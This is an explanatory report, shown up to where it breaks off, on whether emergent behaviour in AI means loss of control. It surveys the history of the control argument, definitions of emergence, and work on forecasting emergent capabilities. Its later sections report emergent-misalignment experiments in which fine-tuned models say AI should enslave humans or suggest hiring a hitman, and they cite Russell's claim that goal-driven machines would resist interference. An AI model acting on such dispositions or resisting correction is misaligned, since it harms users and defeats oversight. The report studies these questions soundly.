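# Does emergent behaviour in AI mean loss of control? Prediction, understanding, and the trade-off between control and usefulness

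## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the early years of electronic computing, and one common argument for expecting it begins with emergence. Large AI systems have abilities that nobody designed into them and that nobody could read off from their parts or from smaller versions (emergent capabilities). They also tend to do things that nobody specified (emergent behaviour). Some writers infer that people cannot control such systems, or can control them only by making them less useful. In full, the argument has four premises:

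1. Capable AI systems have emergent capabilities and emergent behaviour.
2. Nobody can predict what is emergent.
3. Nobody can control what they cannot predict.
4. Nobody can safely put to beneficial use a system that they do not control.

If all four are true, nobody can safely put capable AI systems to beneficial use.

Two supplements to the argument address the obvious ways to regain control. The first is that studying a system until its workings explain and predict everything relevant it does would restore control, but such full understanding may be impossible to achieve. The second is that giving the system few permissions and having a person approve each action would restore safety, but would make the system much less useful to the people it works for.

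The argument holds only if each word keeps the same meaning from one premise to the next. In premise 2, "predict" may mean forecasting which abilities a model will have before anyone has built it, while in premise 3 it may mean foreseeing what a running system will do in the next minute. "Control" in premise 3 may mean command over every action, while premise 4 may require only that harm stays within bounds. The argument also moves from some of what a system does, in premise 1, to the whole system in the conclusion. Similar arguments often rely on such unstated assumptions, which *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews.

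Few writers defend all four premises at once. *Emergence and Control* (meanderingmoose, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that emergence limits control and that most control methods under discussion miss a crucial point about intelligence. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes the unpredictability of current AI systems as one of the few things known about them. Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote a report on loss-of-control risks, draws from this the much milder conclusion that people should monitor the behaviour they cannot fully explain.

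The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to making the whole argument. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he thinks is inadequate when humanity's existence is at stake. He allows that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but thinks partial control is probably not enough in most cases. He also places the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend effort on it, and to his knowledge nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable.

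Yampolskiy quotes a long reply from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between proving mathematically, from stated axioms, that something is impossible and calling it impossible because one cannot see a way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for the mathematical proof. Each "nobody can" in the premises could likewise describe a limit on today's methods or on all possible methods, and the two would have very different consequences.

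### How AI systems come by their abilities

Emergence matters so much to the argument because of how developers make these systems. An engineer who designs a car can explain it part by part and replace a broken part with an identical one. Programmers have traditionally built software in a similar way, from modules whose effects they can predict. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, comes about differently. As CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains, it starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers, its parameters. Developers then train it by giving it examples, and an automatic procedure called backpropagation adjusts the parameters so that the network becomes more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. Nobody writes the fact that apples grow on trees into a large language model, a network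 that learns to predict the next word of a text. The programmers specify how the network is to learn, and end up with billions or trillions of numbers that look random but together may enable it to write stories or computer programs.

CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this broad sense, since people design only the network's simple structure and the training procedure. Many researchers use "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Premise 2 is much more contentious in one sense than in the other.

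Growth here means scale: the number of parameters and the amount of training data and computing power. As scale increases, next-word prediction improves smoothly and predictably. Performance on any particular task changes less regularly, so a developer may know quite accurately how well the next model will predict text and still not know what it will be able to do.

After the first and longest round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model. They train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reward the answers they prefer, to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters automatically, much as the earlier training did. The developers choose the examples and the rewards, but they have to find out afterwards what mechanism the network has ended up with and how it behaves in situations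 unlike the examples.

A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. An agent acts directly, so its unforeseen behaviour can take effect before anybody has looked at it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes robots, corporations and even thermostats. He notes that in AI the word does not imply acting on somebody's behalf. Today an AI agent is usually a language model with access to tools. It can run programs, search the web or send messages, and it works towards a goal in many steps, using each result to help choose the next step. The more of these steps it chooses and carries out without human approval, the more autonomous it is.

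Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims or behaviour and what people want of it, though there is no agreed definition. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty statements of the control problem and related problems, including alignment. They range from building systems that do broadly what their operators intend to building systems that put human values in general into effect. Alignment and control are separate protections. A perfectly aligned system would do no harm even if nobody could stop it, while people might prevent a badly aligned one from doing harm by keeping it within limits. Yampolskiy, drawing on earlier literature, divides control methods in the same way. Capability control limits the harm a system is able to do, using a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or tripwires. Motivational control means designing the system so that it does not aim to do harm.

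Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Arguments that AI cannot be controlled are often about superintelligence, so they may not apply to simpler systems. Yampolskiy deliberately examines the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could control anything simpler. But failure to control it would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy himself describes a fixed program for tic-tac-toe as fully controllable and leaves the cases in between, which include today's systems, to future work.

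### Turing, Wiener and Good

Most parts of the argument are older than the neural networks people now apply it to. Around 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture to a Manchester group, the '51 Society, titled *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951). He described how machines might learn and improve, and thought it probable that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he concluded, people should expect the machines to take control. Turing moved quickly from the machines' superior ability to their taking control, and the passage has no separate premise about prediction.

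In a BBC radio talk in May of that year, *Can digital computers think?*, Turing raised the possibility that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought humanity would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. He did not ask how the operators would recognise a strategic moment.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always correct its operation. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives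 fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, then makes the move with the highest score. A learning machine stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and continues playing with those weights.

After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, Wiener reported, such machines were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, and opponents found their tactics original and often unforeseen. The machines had thereby escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers, who could no longer dictate or foresee their play, although anybody could still have switched them off. The method is recognisably an ancestor of modern training, but Wiener's programmers still chose the factors to be weighed, whereas a neural network learns most of its factors as well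 as their weights.

Wiener's claim about understanding was more careful than the one in the modern form of the argument. He granted that people may eventually comprehend every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would do so long after the machine had finished its task. He compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, people may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. On this account, control requires both power and information that arrives in time to act on it. A machine's speed is therefore a danger in itself, even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators.

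Wiener also described a failure that involves no surprise about how the machine works. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory does what he specified, and an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Russell builds on this warning. He argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it to succeed. Control could be lost in this way even if emergence were entirely predictable, because Russell predicts the behaviour from the objective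 and does not rely on premise 2.

The same article contains the classic statement of the supplement about usefulness. Wiener wrote that slaveholders wanted two things of a slave: intelligence, so that the slave could help with their tasks, and subservience. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, who must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener did not measure how much of one must be given up for the other, and the word "complete" allows for a good deal of both. Russell disputes that the two must conflict in a machine, which unlike a slave need have no interests of its own. He proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Under the assumptions of his model, such a machine has a reason to defer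 to people and never has an incentive to prevent them from switching it off.

The statistician I. J. Good opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

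Writers who quote the sentence often drop the proviso, as an article in Gizmodo points out, although everything hopeful in the passage depends on it. In Good's account, the builders would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust its instructions even though its docility was in doubt. He expected a theory of the brain to make the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine only "partly explicable", and he declined to guess what principles the later ones, designed by machines, would follow.

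Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before there was much to test. There is now a large body of experiments and, since 2026, a record of serious incidents with AI agents. The table lists the evidence that would count against each step of the argument and where in the report to find the test.

| Step | What would defeat it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems have emergent capabilities (premise 1), and nobody can predict them (premise 2) | Reliable forecasts of a model's abilities before training | What emergence means, and how far emergent capabilities can be predicted |
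| Capable systems have emergent behaviour (premise 1), which escapes its developers | Methods that find and remove unwanted behaviour dependably | Unintended behaviour produced by training, and whether it can be corrected |
| Nobody can control what they cannot predict (premise 3) | Systems that surprise people and still stay within the limits people set | What control is, and the degrees of losing it; Whether what cannot be predicted cannot be controlled; What the incidents of 2026 show |
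| Full understanding would restore control but may be out of reach (first supplement) | Control that works with less understanding, or a way to get all of it | How much understanding control needs, and how much can be had |
| Tighter control costs usefulness (second supplement) | Controls that cost little, or that make a system more useful | What control costs in usefulness |
| Nobody can safely use a system that they do not control (premise 4) | Safe and beneficial use under partial control | Whether partial control is enough for beneficial use |

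## What emergence means, and how far emergent capabilities can be predicted

Premise 2 is that nobody can predict what is emergent. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers use "emergent" in different senses. The premise is true by definition in some of them, false in others, and close to the reverse of the truth in one. The senses also differ in who is unable to predict, which may be a developer who has not yet trained a model, somebody watching a system run, or any possible observer.

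### Weak and strong emergence

The definition of emergence that best fits computer programs comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). Bedau considers a system of small parts and a rule that determines how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result. The external conditions are the system's starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including chance events.

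Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Some starting patterns are easy to predict, such as a block of four cells that never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five connected cells, grows irregularly, scatters debris and sends out small travelling patterns called gliders. Bedau asks whether it would grow for ever on an infinite grid, and as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run it.

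Bedau insists that this kind of unpredictability does not come from human weakness. Even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being with immense powers of calculation, would have to simulate the system, though it would do so much faster than people can. Weak emergence rules out only predicting the outcome without simulation. Anyone who has the rule, the external conditions and a fast enough computer can still learn the outcome before the original system reaches it.

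A neural network's answers are plausibly weakly emergent, since nobody has a general method of working them out that is faster than running the network. But a developer can see an answer in advance by running a copy on the same prompt with the same random choices. The developer cannot do this for prompts that have not been written or a network that does not yet exist. In those cases, the developer lacks information about the external conditions (the prompt) or the rule itself (the network), which is a more ordinary kind of ignorance than the one Bedau describes.

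Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that emergence requires more than the need to simulate a system. The system's large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a complete list. Without this condition, a system that produced patternless noise could count as emergent just because nobody could foresee the noise.

Strong emergence is a much more radical idea. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the level below. He warns in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), and again in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), that writers use the word "emergence" for two quite different concepts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could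 not deduce what it is like to see red. But Chalmers also thinks further laws of nature connect brain states with conscious states, so someone who knew those laws could presumably predict one from the other.

Chalmers gives no reason to think that the abilities of AI systems are strongly emergent. If they were, that would be the best possible support for premise 2. He includes connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among his examples of systems whose emergent properties can be deduced from low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty". A network's output is calculated from known numbers by arithmetic. Even a conscious AI system would not necessarily be an exception, because in Chalmers's scheme a system can have a new quality, such as experience, without any new behaviour.

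Chalmers, unlike Bedau, counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. What is unexpected depends on the observer, and in an early note that he attached to the 2002 paper, he describes emergence as "a psychological property". On this definition, an ability could be emergent for the public but not for the engineers who had been watching the training curves, and it could stop being emergent once people learned to expect it.

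### Undesigned abilities and group behaviour

Some AI researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this usage in studies of numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. An ability that is emergent in this sense need not surprise anyone. A developer who trains a model on many statutes and judgments may well expect it to learn some legal reasoning. Krakauer and colleagues observe that the more information about the world language contains, the less surprising it is when a model learns an ability from language, but they add that nobody knows how much it contains.

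Nobody has a list of a language model's undesigned abilities, because training does not explicitly include the tasks involved. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that people probably do not know the full range of tasks that a language model can perform when prompted. A developer might correctly predict legal reasoning and still miss an ability that nobody thought of testing.

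Groups have properties that their members lack. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a flock, in which each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. Together the birds coordinate to avoid obstacles. Insects that leave chemical traces for one another can divide a colony's resources efficiently, although no insect has a plan for the colony. Someone who had studied only single birds would be unlikely to foresee the flock's behaviour, but someone who knew the three rules could simulate it, and someone who had watched many flocks could predict a good deal without a simulation. Tests on one AI agent at a time may likewise fail to predict what many agents will do together, as happened in the incidents of 2026.

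### Emergence as a simpler description

Much of the scientific discussion of emergence goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Later writers have drawn almost opposite lessons from it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) summarises it as the claim that complex systems may acquire new properties that nobody could predict, even from a precise quantitative understanding of the systems' microscopic details. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to mean the new variables and rules that describe a system at a larger scale.

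They call the move to such variables coarse-graining. To follow a fluid molecule by molecule, a physicist would need the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics for the same reason. Emergence in this sense makes a system far easier to describe, predict and control, and it doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

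If "emergent" has this meaning, Premise 2 is nearly backwards, because someone who has found the right coarse-grained variables can predict the large-scale behaviour while ignoring almost all the lower-level detail.

Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if researchers could identify such variables inside the network and show that they explain the ability without reference to individual weights. This is partly because they distinguish between two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as a body of water, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from a rich environment or from training data. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, so it may have programmed the ability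 in piece by piece. A sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence, because an ordinary computer program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds a final loop also improves suddenly.

OthelloGPT is one of the better candidates for emergence in the strict sense. Researchers trained this small network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. A later study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses this model to choose legal moves. They consider the evidence for emergence in language models in general provocative but incomplete.

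Their criterion thus casts doubt on premise 1, since hardly anyone has shown that the abilities of current systems are emergent in this sense. That is not very reassuring, because if a system has no simpler description, an outsider has no easy way to predict it. Prediction would therefore be harder without emergence than with it. Krakauer and colleagues cite interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic who found that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms, even in relatively simple contexts.

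### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

People debating AI safety usually use "emergent" as Wei and colleagues defined it. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A trend line through the smaller models' scores would then fail to predict the larger models' scores.

Wei and colleagues gathered published results, rather than training new models, and plotted scores against training compute, measured in FLOPs, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used in training. Their main evidence is eight tasks tested across five families of models, with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. On all eight, performance stayed near chance until some scale and then rose well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters), and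 Google's LaMDA models stayed there until about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

Such jumps can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of what words mean in different sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM later passed the test without either change, after training with about eight times as much compute. Experts can also overestimate the scale needed. In one study, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow written instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones, but another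 team soon obtained the benefit in smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Better data, for example, may lower it.

Wei and colleagues also noticed that the evidence might be flawed, because many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer and so could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks where scores rose suddenly, they measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. The loss fell steadily as models grew, even among small models whose test scores were still at chance.

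Schaeffer and colleagues base their whole reply on this observation. They begin with a model's accuracy on a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts at each step. They suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows, and for illustration they use the power law (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability p of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If a task requires L correct tokens in a row and the test accepts only a perfect answer, the probability of passing is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p).

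For an answer of 20 tokens this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a perfect answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column falls steadily, while the middle column stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. On a test with a thousand questions, the model in the top row would almost certainly score exactly zero, even though it gets half of the tokens right. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

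Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models available to them, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers scored the answers as right or wrong, ability on the longer answers appeared suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. Using a much larger set of questions, they also found that the small models performed above chance even under right-or-wrong scoring.

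Schaeffer and colleagues checked the pattern on a larger scale using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified on it appeared under two ways of scoring. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps under multiple-choice scoring disappeared when they used the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gave to each option. They also made an ability appear emergent in simple image-reconstruction networks by counting a reconstruction as successful only if its error fell below a cutoff.

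Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself says only that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and expressly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also says that the best metric may depend on what people care about.

That concession matters a great deal for premise 2. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a nearly correct invoice total is of little use to a customer. For such purposes, the smooth curve shows only progress towards the useful ability that the sudden curve measures. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also object that the measure of interest may be discontinuous by nature in many practical settings and in policy.

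A smooth measure is also useful for forecasting a jump only if someone is already tracking it. To forecast the jump in arithmetic, a developer would have had to choose arithmetic as a task, write questions with known answers, record the per-token accuracy of several small models, and know how many consecutive correct tokens a right answer requires. All of this is easy afterwards, when the questions already exist. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves for their six tasks but reported that these did not enable them to predict the scale at which performance would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps had a regular cause and so might be predictable, but not that anyone could have forecast an ability that nobody had yet thought to measure.

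Later work has also found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The author presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage thesis. The ability is sudden but predictable, because anyone who knows the minimum can say in advance which networks have too few layers. Suddenness and unpredictability are therefore separate properties, though Wei and colleagues' definition combines them.

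### Attempts to forecast new abilities

Wei and colleagues note that the curves relating a model's average loss to its scale hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. A single ability can improve much less smoothly. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These findings are compatible because loss is an average over every kind of text, so a skill that affects few of the tokens can change abruptly without visibly changing the average. For the same reason, a composite score over many tests can rise steadily while scores on single tests jump.

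Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' loss with their performance on specific tasks. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed almost identically, whatever their size and however much text they had been trained on. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad examinations and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), models of every size scored at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means that a model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 11%, as a geometric average.

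Du and colleagues also checked the two examinations with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until about the same threshold, which is evidence that scoring alone does not explain the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model is better at the task.

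A loss threshold is useful for prediction only after someone has observed it. Once one model's loss has fallen below 2.2 and it has begun to do mathematics, a developer can estimate how much training the next model of the same kind will need to reach that point. Before then, as Du and colleagues stress, nobody can find the threshold by extrapolating the scores of models that haven't reached it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens.

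Snell and colleagues studied this harder case. They asked whether someone whose models all perform at chance on a task can predict when a future model will start to succeed. They fine-tuned the weak models on examples of the task and found that a fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier success began.

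To make the forecast, Snell and colleagues model performance as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss, B is the score it gets by chance, E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, and A is how fast the score then improves as loss falls. They fine-tune weak models on varying numbers of examples, D, and fit a curve on which E equals k(log D)^α + C, with k, α and C estimated from the data. They then extend the curve to the few examples that would fit in a prompt. The value of E there is the predicted loss at which the ability starts to appear without fine-tuning.

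For the main test, they made predictions using only saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true value of E, which is measured on the same scale as the loss. They then discarded the stronger copies to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed at the task. The factor was 3.9 for a set of mathematical word problems, but only 1.9 for common-sense questions and 2.3 for grammatical acceptability.

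This result refutes the claim that sudden abilities are always unpredictable, but the predictions don't reach far ahead. The step from GPT-3 to PaLM, at which models began to succeed at Word in Context, was about eightfold. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of 4 with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for tasks on which smaller models already performed above chance. In a more ambitious trial, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion. They also suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

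Later research has improved some forecasts and found new reasons why others fail. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability, instead of averaging the loss equally over all tokens. With these weights, the scores of smaller models predicted those of larger ones. Predictions made during training had a mean squared error of 0.0001, which means a typical error of about one percentage point on a score between 0 and 1. This supports the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that progress can look regular with the right measure. However, someone has to know which ability to forecast before they can choose the weights.

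*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial parameters. On an addition task with longer numbers than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave in the same way, a forecast based only on size and data could at best give the probability that an ability will appear, and two training runs that differ only in their seed could end differently. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that occur at the same time on several continuous measures. Both results come from small networks, and it is uncertain how far they apply to large ones.

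Forecasts based on training compute are also limited because a model's abilities can change after its first round of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that later fine-tuning often draws out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. The study therefore tries to estimate the best performance attainable at a given level of compute, which is arguably more useful to a safety planner than the average. New ways of using a model have a similar effect. In Wei and colleagues' examples, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Before anyone tried this, even a developer who had tested such a model thoroughly could have underestimated its abilities.

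Researchers have not settled whether the jumps are genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, ask whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on one measure and gradual on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the answer depends partly on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on the mathematical form of the metric. The dispute matters less for premise 2 than it might seem, because a gradual improvement that nobody was measuring can surprise a forecaster as easily as a jump can.

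### How far premise 2 holds for capabilities

Premise 2 is false as a universal claim about capabilities. Developers can predict a future model's loss very accurately. They can also predict its performance on a familiar task reasonably well once smaller models do better than chance, and sometimes a little before that. The universal claim is not true under any of the definitions of emergence either. Simulation can predict weakly emergent behaviour, strong emergence does not apply to a neural network's outputs on Chalmers's own account, and emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense makes prediction easier.

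Nobody can give a reliable and complete account of what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Every forecasting method described here starts from a named task and a way of scoring it, so none can reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. For tasks on which all existing models fail, these methods can forecast only a short way ahead. The experiments do not show that better methods are impossible, although the results on random seeds suggest that some forecasts may never be better than probabilities.

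The narrower claim also applies only to the time before training. Once the model exists, its developers can test it before anyone else uses it and discover much of what they could not predict. Their tests may miss abilities, especially those that depend on later fine-tuning or new ways of prompting. But premise 3 requires that people still cannot foresee what matters about a system once they have it to test, and whether they can depends on what the system tends to do as well as what it can do.

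## Unintended behaviour produced by training, and whether it can be corrected

A new ability does not by itself make an AI system harder to control. A model that suddenly learns to add long numbers can go on doing what its users ask, and will probably be more useful to them. Loss of control generally also requires a tendency to do things that people do not want, which a model can acquire without gaining any new ability. Ability still matters, because a tendency to deceive does little harm in a model too weak to deceive anyone. But the argument that emergent behaviour means loss of control depends on unwanted tendencies that developers neither foresee nor manage to remove.

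### Emergent misalignment

In the best-studied example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). Every answer was code with a security flaw and no warning about it, and the requests never mentioned security. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

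To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values. According to their supplement, they discarded incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while about 20% of the fine-tuned version's answers were misaligned. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect. The researchers called the misalignment "emergent" because it increased with the models' ability, following the definition by Wei and colleagues.

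Three control conditions help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The third group, "jailbroken" models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not give malicious answers to innocent questions. The models trained on insecure code were nearly the opposite, since they typically still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the training answers matters, as well as their content.

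Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen the result. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team had done "a little survey" describing the experiment without revealing the outcome, and that the respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by other researchers, likewise reports that the experts surveyed found the result highly unexpected. A small survey is modest evidence, but nobody has produced an earlier prediction of the result.

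Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes considerably when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses were misaligned after fine-tuning on two sets of harmless preferences. Rates of 20% or 50% are well above that, but a rate of a few per cent shows little unless researchers also report the rate for the same model after harmless training.

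### A malicious character and a quick repair

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable kinds of content. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave.

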